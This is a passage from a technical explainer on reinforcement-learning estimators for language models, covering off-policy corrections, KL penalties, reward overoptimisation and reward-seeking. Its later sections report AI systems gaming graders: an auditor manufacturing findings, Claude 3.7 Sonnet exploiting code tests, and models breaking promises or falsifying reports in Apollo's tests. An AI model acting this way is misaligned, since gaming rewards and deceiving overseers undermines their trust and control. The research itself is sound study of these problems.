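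An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics using GSPO's clipping, with and without the ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that GSPO's shared ratio obscures differences between tokens, and *HISPO* (2026) makes the same criticism about segments of a long solution.

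*CISPO*, from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps a gradient for every token. With PPO's clipping, a rare token with a positive advantage can lose its gradient by going from a probability of 1% to just 1.3%. CISPO caps the ratio but treats it as a constant, so the token's log-probability still has a gradient:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_i \sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t}, \epsilon_{\max})\big)\, \hat A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

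Here $T$ is the total number of tokens, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that backpropagation treats its contents as constants. CISPO is REINFORCE with truncated token ratios, so it is biased both by the truncation and by ignoring earlier tokens.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared three of these losses on an 8-billion-parameter model. According to their fitted learning curves, GSPO and CISPO would both reach a much higher success rate on mathematics problems than DAPO's clipped loss. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

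The methods can treat the same response very differently. Suppose a response with a positive advantage has three tokens, which are now 6, 0.9 and 0.2 times as likely as when the generator sampled them. The table shows the factor that multiplies each token's gradient, ignoring averaging over tokens.

| Method | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
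| PPO, clipping range 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| CISPO, cap of 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| IcePop, range 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| GSPO | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

GSPO comes close to the exact correction here only because the response is short and its ratios nearly cancel.

### How old can the responses be?

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics, using data up to 10 updates old and capping each response's ratio at 8. The effective sample size fell first. The KL divergence between the generators' policy and the current one then rose sharply, and accuracy collapsed.

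Their remedy, VCPO, keeps the cap and makes two changes. It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective share of the batch, relative to the share with fresh data. It also uses the baseline with the lowest variance for old data,

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, \lVert g_i \rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\, \lVert g_i \rVert^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the score of response $i$. With fresh data, every $w_i$ is 1, and this is the optimal baseline of Weaver and Tao. Measuring the exact score lengths made each step 19% slower. Huang and colleagues found that response length, the cheap substitute that Hao and colleagues used, was a poor guide to score length.

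| Task | Before training | Synchronous training | VCPO with old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, arithmetic puzzles | 1.6% | 38.4%, 143 GPU-hours | 41.9%, 90 GPU-hours |
| Math500 | 40.2% | 72.0%, 134 GPU-hours | 71.6%, 93 GPU-hours |
| AIME 2025 with tools | 5.3% | 26.7%, 420 GPU-hours | 27.8%, 169 GPU-hours |

The data was up to 10 updates old in the first two tasks and up to 2 in the third. On AIME, VCPO used 2.5 times less GPU time because it needed 220 steps instead of 300 and each step used 1.8 times less GPU time.

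VCPO also stayed stable with data up to 128 updates old. A learning rate ten times lower made ordinary truncated training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and was less accurate. In the test with Qwen2 1.5B, GSPO, truncation and masking all failed to keep training stable. Huang and colleagues deliberately ran that test on a worst case, GPUs known for larger numerical differences, and did not test mixture-of-experts models.

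Simpler corrections can be enough under better conditions. Khatri and colleagues trained with CISPO for 100,000 GPU-hours without instability, using data up to 8 updates old. Their batches had at least 768 responses, compared with 64 in the worst-case test, and they had reduced the mismatch between the two programs.

### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The exact KL divergence from the policy to the reference model is a sum over all possible responses, so trainers have to estimate the penalty too. For a response $y$ sampled from the policy, let $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. The three common estimators, which John Schulman described, are

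$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w.$$

The average of the estimator $k_1$ is the KL divergence, but individual values can be negative. $k_3$ adds $w - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero because the reference model's probabilities sum to one, so $k_3$ is also unbiased. It is never negative and usually varies less than $k_1$. $k_2$ is biased, but accurate when the two models are close.

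Trainers who use GRPO usually add $k_3$ to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating an unbiased estimate generally gives the wrong gradient. The average of an estimate $k$ depends on the parameters in two ways:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)].$$

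The first term is the change in the estimate for a given response. The second is the change in how likely the policy is to write each response, as in REINFORCE. Differentiating the loss gives only the first term, and placing the estimate in the reward gives only the second.

We can see what each choice does in the earlier example with two answers, where the policy gives the good answer with probability 0.25 and the reference model gives it with probability 0.5. A negative gradient means the penalty pushes the policy back towards the reference model.

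| Estimator | After a good answer | After a bad answer | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.69 | 0.41 | 0.131 | 0 | −0.206 |
| $k_2$ | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.122 | −0.206 | +0.030 |
| $k_3$ | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.131 | −0.250 | +0.044 |
| Correct value | – | – | 0.131 | −0.206 | −0.206 |

In the loss, $k_1$ only adds noise, because its gradient is the score, which averages to zero. $k_2$ gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong. $k_3$ gives the gradient of a different quantity, the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy.

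Reversing the divergence changes the best policy. Tang and Munos show that, for a single choice among responses, the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{u - r(y)},$$

where $u$ makes the probabilities sum to one. AlphaGo Zero's search approximates a solution of the same form. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, the better response gets a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.88. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the worse response keeps about 1%, whereas the intended penalty would leave it almost nothing.

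### In the reward or in the loss?

InstructGPT placed $k_1$ in the reward, which gives the correct gradient. In the example, placing $k_3$ there instead pushes the policy the wrong way. The good answer has become too rare, but it gets a larger penalty than the bad one, so training makes it even rarer.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with RLOO. Training with $k_3$ in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every value of $\beta$ tested, and training with $k_1$ in the loss was often unstable. The other two combinations were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better results than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions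 with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher.

In a similar test, Tang and Munos found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model earned about the same reward at a given divergence whether they used a correct gradient or put $k_3$ in the loss. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered. But when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match one with 70 billion parameters, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ in the loss reduced it little.

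The usual loss also ignores how a token affects later text. With $\ell_t$ for the logarithm of the policy's probability of token $y_t$ divided by the reference model's, the full gradient averages the first of these expressions, while even a correct token-by-token loss averages only the second:

$$\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} \ell_s\Big) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \sum_t \ell_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

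The first method also penalizes a token for leading to text that the reference model would hardly ever write. Tang and Munos reduced the divergence faster with this method when matching the larger model.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, prefer the second expression for reasoning models because the first penalizes each token for the divergence of everything after it, and these models write very long responses. They correct the gradient of $k_3$ by multiplying $k_3$ by $\pi_\theta/\mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta)$. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient restores the missing term. Their full method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. The method also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights, so this result doesn't establish where the penalty should go.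 Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, which may explain why they reached a different conclusion.

It is also unclear how well a KL penalty protects against old data. Shah and colleagues found that both stable combinations, with $\beta = 0.005$, prevented instability in highly asynchronous training. When Huang and colleagues put the penalty in the reward with $\beta = 0.001$, training still collapsed, and peak accuracy was lower than without the penalty. The weaker penalty may explain the different results, but the models and tasks also differed.

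### Which choices raise the ceiling?

A method that learns faster early on may still end up worse. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the success rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{half}}/C)^b}.$$

$C$ is the amount of computation, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{half}}$ is the computation that gives half the total gain. A larger $b$ makes the curve steeper. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO variants that had no KL penalty.

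| Choice | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| GSPO or CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer of both programs | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Leaving out groups with identical rewards | Higher ceiling |
| Dropping problems once the model solves 90% of attempts | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches or longer responses | Higher ceiling, slower start |
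| PipelineRL instead of generating and training in turns | Similar ceiling, reached faster |
| Dividing advantages by the spread in each group, in the whole batch, or not at all | Little difference |
| 8 to 32 responses per prompt, with the same total | Almost none |

More precise arithmetic reduces the mismatch between the two programs, so the choices of precision and loss both concern how importance ratios are handled. GRPO's normalisation, by contrast, made little difference here.

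Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. With DAPO's loss, the ceiling was similar to CISPO's, but $b$ was 1.77 instead of 2.01. The 32-bit final layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Whether a choice changes the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe.

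The ceilings in the early comparisons are also less certain than those for ScaleRL. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the fits left out the first 1,500, so its ceiling is extrapolated from a short stretch of training. Three runs of ScaleRL suggested an error margin of 0.02, but less stable methods may vary more. For ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

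Later work supports the use of such curves for prediction, but raises doubts about measuring ceilings. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only late in training, with far more computation than most researchers can afford. Several 2026 studies instead use a law in which each doubling of computation adds the same amount,

$$R(C) = R_0 + b \log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

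which has no ceiling at all. Both laws fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. If a short run fits both laws equally well, it cannot show whether a change to the method has raised the ceiling or only made learning faster.

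## Can a better estimator make a model better aligned?

Adjusting for old data and computing the KL penalty correctly bring an estimate closer to the policy gradient. But this is the gradient of the training reward, which may differ from what people want. A better estimator helps a policy get more of that reward, so it improves alignment only while increasing the reward also gives people more of what they want. It can also remove faults that a worse estimator introduced, such as the long wrong answers that GRPO's division by length encourages.

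### Two errors that multiply

Let $s$ be the average cosine similarity between a gradient estimate and the gradient of the training reward, and let $\kappa$ be the cosine similarity between the gradient of the training reward and the gradient of what people want. If the estimate is unbiased, its noise averages to zero in every direction, so its average cosine similarity to the gradient of what people want is about $\kappa s$. A better baseline or a larger batch raises $s$, but only a better reward raises $\kappa$.

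| | Noisy estimate, s = 0.3 | Accurate estimate, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward mostly agrees with people, κ = 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Reward conflicts with people, κ = −0.2 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

In the second row, raising the reward makes responses worse, and the accurate estimate makes them worse three times as fast. This could not happen in Go, because winning was exactly what DeepMind wanted, so $\kappa$ was always 1. In RLHF, $\kappa$ can fall as training moves the policy away from the responses that people compared.

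### How far can a policy follow a reward model?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when a higher score from a reward model stops indicating a better policy. Paying people to judge policies throughout training would have cost too much, so InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model took their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They used PPO to train policies to score well on a proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the same policies.

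The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimisation* as this second phase, in which more proxy reward means less true reward. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

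The score is zero at the start, and its unit is the standard deviation of the gold scores. Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the weight of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d_{\text{peak}}) = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}.$$

The gold score falls back to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ times the value of $d$ at the peak. The divergence is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when the divergence is 20 and returns to zero at 148. With $\beta = 0.15$, it peaks at 1.55 when the divergence is 106.

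Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so policies could optimize against them further and gain more. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score. Both reached their peak at almost the same divergence.

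Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, the gold score keeps rising, half as fast as the proxy score.

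The experiment's gold model only approximates human judgement, so the results leave out cases where people prefer answers that merely look good. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### Does the method of optimisation matter?

Gao and colleagues compared PPO with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the original policy writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n involves no training, and its divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 10 for 60,000 responses. Best-of-n needed less divergence than PPO both to improve and to overoptimise.

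But at the same *proxy score*, the two methods had similar gold scores, so the gold score depended more on how far the proxy score had risen than on which method raised it. PPO's gold score was slightly lower at first but reached a higher peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, so the problem is not specific to policy gradients. The formula for PPO fitted well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

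Gao and colleagues tried several KL penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. For a given distance, it allowed a higher proxy score but no measurable gain in gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. The result is compatible with labellers rating InstructGPT higher when it was trained with a moderate penalty, since stopping early helps if training would otherwise go past the peak in gold score.

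PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, which also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why. The update rule may therefore itself affect how badly a policy exploits its reward.

The comparison by Ahmadian and colleagues gives more direct evidence. RLOO and PPO used the same reward model, but RLOO had a higher win rate when GPT-4 judged the responses. A better estimator can therefore produce better responses as well as higher rewards, at least while the reward model's scores agree with GPT-4's judgments. However, those judgments are a narrow measure of alignment, and a single win rate does not show how each method behaves past the peak. A stricter test would be to train the same model on the same reward with several estimators, then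 compare gold scores, honesty and variety at equal proxy scores.

### Changing the reward instead

Collecting new human labels during training improves the reward model where the policy now operates. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a trainer splits a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

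In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, four rounds would raise the score at a divergence of 20 from 0.90 to 2.14. This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption with repeated training.

Rosu and Wang (2026) also had to change the reward in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, which trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. Their first two rewards scored one investigation at a time, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

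They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this method proved harder to exploit. They also added target models with no hidden behaviors, which kept false alarms rare. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### When the reward has rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes very large errors often enough. Extreme errors are very rare when the error distribution has *light tails* and much more common when it has *heavy tails*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

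Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than $M$ is $1/M^2$. A policy can then move a little probability to such responses and leave the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged.

| Size of error | Probability under the original model | Probability under the new policy | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 100 | 0.128 |
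| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 |

The second policy gets ten times the extra reward at less than a sixth of the divergence, so no fixed penalty weight removes the incentive. The same strategy is ineffective with normally distributed errors, because giving a 1% probability to errors above 10 standard deviations adds only about 0.1 to the average reward, at a divergence of 0.48.

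A policy gradient would have trouble finding the policies in the table. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 responses during PPO. If the policy had stayed the same throughout, a response with a probability of 1 in 100 million would have had about a 0.3% chance of being sampled even once. This difficulty provides accidental protection, which better exploration would weaken.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, since many real-world quantities do. Even light tails are probably not enough for safety, because systematic errors, such as rewarding length, can produce the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments even when no error is enormous.

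### Why responses become less varied

Training with even a perfect reward model can reduce the variety of a policy's answers, because expected reward does not depend on how many different good answers the policy gives. After training with REINFORCE, AlphaGo's policy was less useful for guiding search, presumably because it concentrated its probability on fewer moves.

Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and each answer has its own logit. A and B earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. The exact policy gradient changes each logit by the answer's probability times its advantage, which is +0.18 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.24 for C. A's logit rises three times as much as B's only because A was already three times as likely. The natural policy gradient removes the probability factor and raises both logits by the same amount.

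| Share of good answers | A and B, ordinary gradient | A and B, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, at the start | 30%, 10% | 30%, 10% |
| 90% | 80%, 10% | 67.5%, 22.5% |
| 99% | 95%, 4% | 74%, 25% |

With the ordinary gradient, B eventually disappears, even though the gradient is exact and the reward is correct. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" in reinforcement learning more generally. Responses in a language model share parameters, so the effect may be weaker or stronger than in this example.

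A better estimator can also preserve variety that a noisy one would lose by chance. Suppose a policy already gives only A and B, and the trainer uses no baseline. Each sampled answer has a reward of 1, so the update makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. The average update is zero, but the probabilities change at random until the policy hardly ever samples one of the answers. With the mean reward as the baseline, every advantage is zero, so the probabilities stop changing.

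A KL penalty also preserves variety, but only among responses with nearly equal scores. If A starts out three times as likely as B and they score the same, A is still three times as likely at the optimum of the penalised objective. But if the reward model wrongly scores A 0.1 higher, then with InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02 that ratio grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so a small error in the reward model can almost eliminate a good answer.

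### What does an update reinforce?

A policy gradient makes rewarded actions more likely, but many different changes inside a network can do that, and they may have different effects in new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

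Suppose a cleaning robot picks up an object with a probability set by the logit $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the object is litter, and $x_2$ is 3 if a supervisor is present. In training, both conditions always hold. At first $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the robot responds only to litter and picks it up 88% of the time.

After a rewarded pick-up, the gradient is 0.12 for $w_1$ and 0.36 for $w_2$. The update changes $w_2$ more, even though its input had no part in the robot's decision, because changing $w_2$ has more effect on the logit. With more training, the robot may start picking up things that are not litter whenever a supervisor is there. A larger batch would not help, because the exact gradient has the same proportions. The trainer needs situations in which only one of the two conditions holds.

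The update strengthens whatever would have made the sampled action more likely, so it is slightly wrong to say that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Turner (2022) originally described policy gradients this way in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and corrected the essay a few months later.

### Does a trained policy aim at reward?

Turner's main argument still holds after the correction. In REINFORCE, the reward is only a number that multiplies the update, so the policy need not represent it, let alone value it. But many researchers, he argues, assume that reinforcement learning produces *reward optimizers* because it selects for high reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward.

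Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If robots get a reward whenever, and only when, they put away litter, one that aims at tidiness does as well in training as one that aims at reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making it their goal.

He also argues that an agent that has learned to value tidiness would avoid seizing control of its own reward, because doing so would reinforce that behavior and make the agent care less about tidiness later. Mathematical results that guarantee the highest possible reward do not change his view, because they require the agent to explore far more than any real system could.

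Turner limits his argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO that do not use a model of the environment. He accepts that training on many different tasks might favour thinking about reward, since this helps with every task, unlike habits specific to one. He had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. The text used to pretrain such a model already describes rewards, graders and tests, so reinforcement learning can strengthen the idea of pleasing a grader without first having to produce it.

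Others reject the conclusion more broadly. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Olli Järviniemi, in a review of Turner's essay, agreed that reward is not the target by definition but considered some forms of reward-seeking very likely. He cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which exploited the tests meant to check its code.

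Such cheating does not settle the dispute. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about its grader. Conversely, a model that reasons about its grader may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the paper behind Højmark and colleagues' article, addresses the difficulty that a model pursuing the grader's approval acts identically to one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore created a conflict by training two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks about what graders and other authorities prefer. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops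 in Python, while users or developers prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse.

The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing the two copies rules out some simpler explanations, such as the articles merely bringing comprehensions to mind.

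Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. The gap stayed small when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers.

Two further tasks tested honesty. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then complete its work only by breaking the promise. In the other, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In both, the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader.

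To check the method, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. The grader gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the original. They also trained three models, each to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model favoured.

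These results are evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves language models indifferent to their graders. They do not show that o3 met Turner's stricter definition, because the test does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to achieve something else. They also come from a single run, and Højmark and colleagues compared different amounts of training rather than different estimators.

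The effect may not be general. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or o3's result may depend on details that OpenAI has not published.

### Why might reward-seeking spread?

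*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to develop the idea that varied training favours reward-seeking. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, each with its own useful habit. For a fixed number of responses, each habit gets only a hundredth of the practice it would get from training on its kind of task alone, but reasoning about what the grader will score highly can earn reward on all 100. In the toy model, such reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the tasks are varied enough.

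Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to measure which pressures make a trait more common during training, so that trainers can address the cause of a bad trait instead of its symptoms. The researchers verified the framework experimentally on several models and training pipelines.

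A simple case shows how such pressures work. If a share $P$ of a policy's responses has some trait, then under the exact natural policy gradient, with a separate logit for each response, the share changes at the rate

$$P(1-P)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{trait}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{no trait}]\big).$$

A trait that adds 0.1 to the average reward spreads 25 times as fast when half the responses have it as when 1% do. The formula applies equally to honesty and to flattering the grader. An unbiased estimator with less noise doesn't change this average rate, but it makes a rare trait, good or bad, less likely to disappear by chance.
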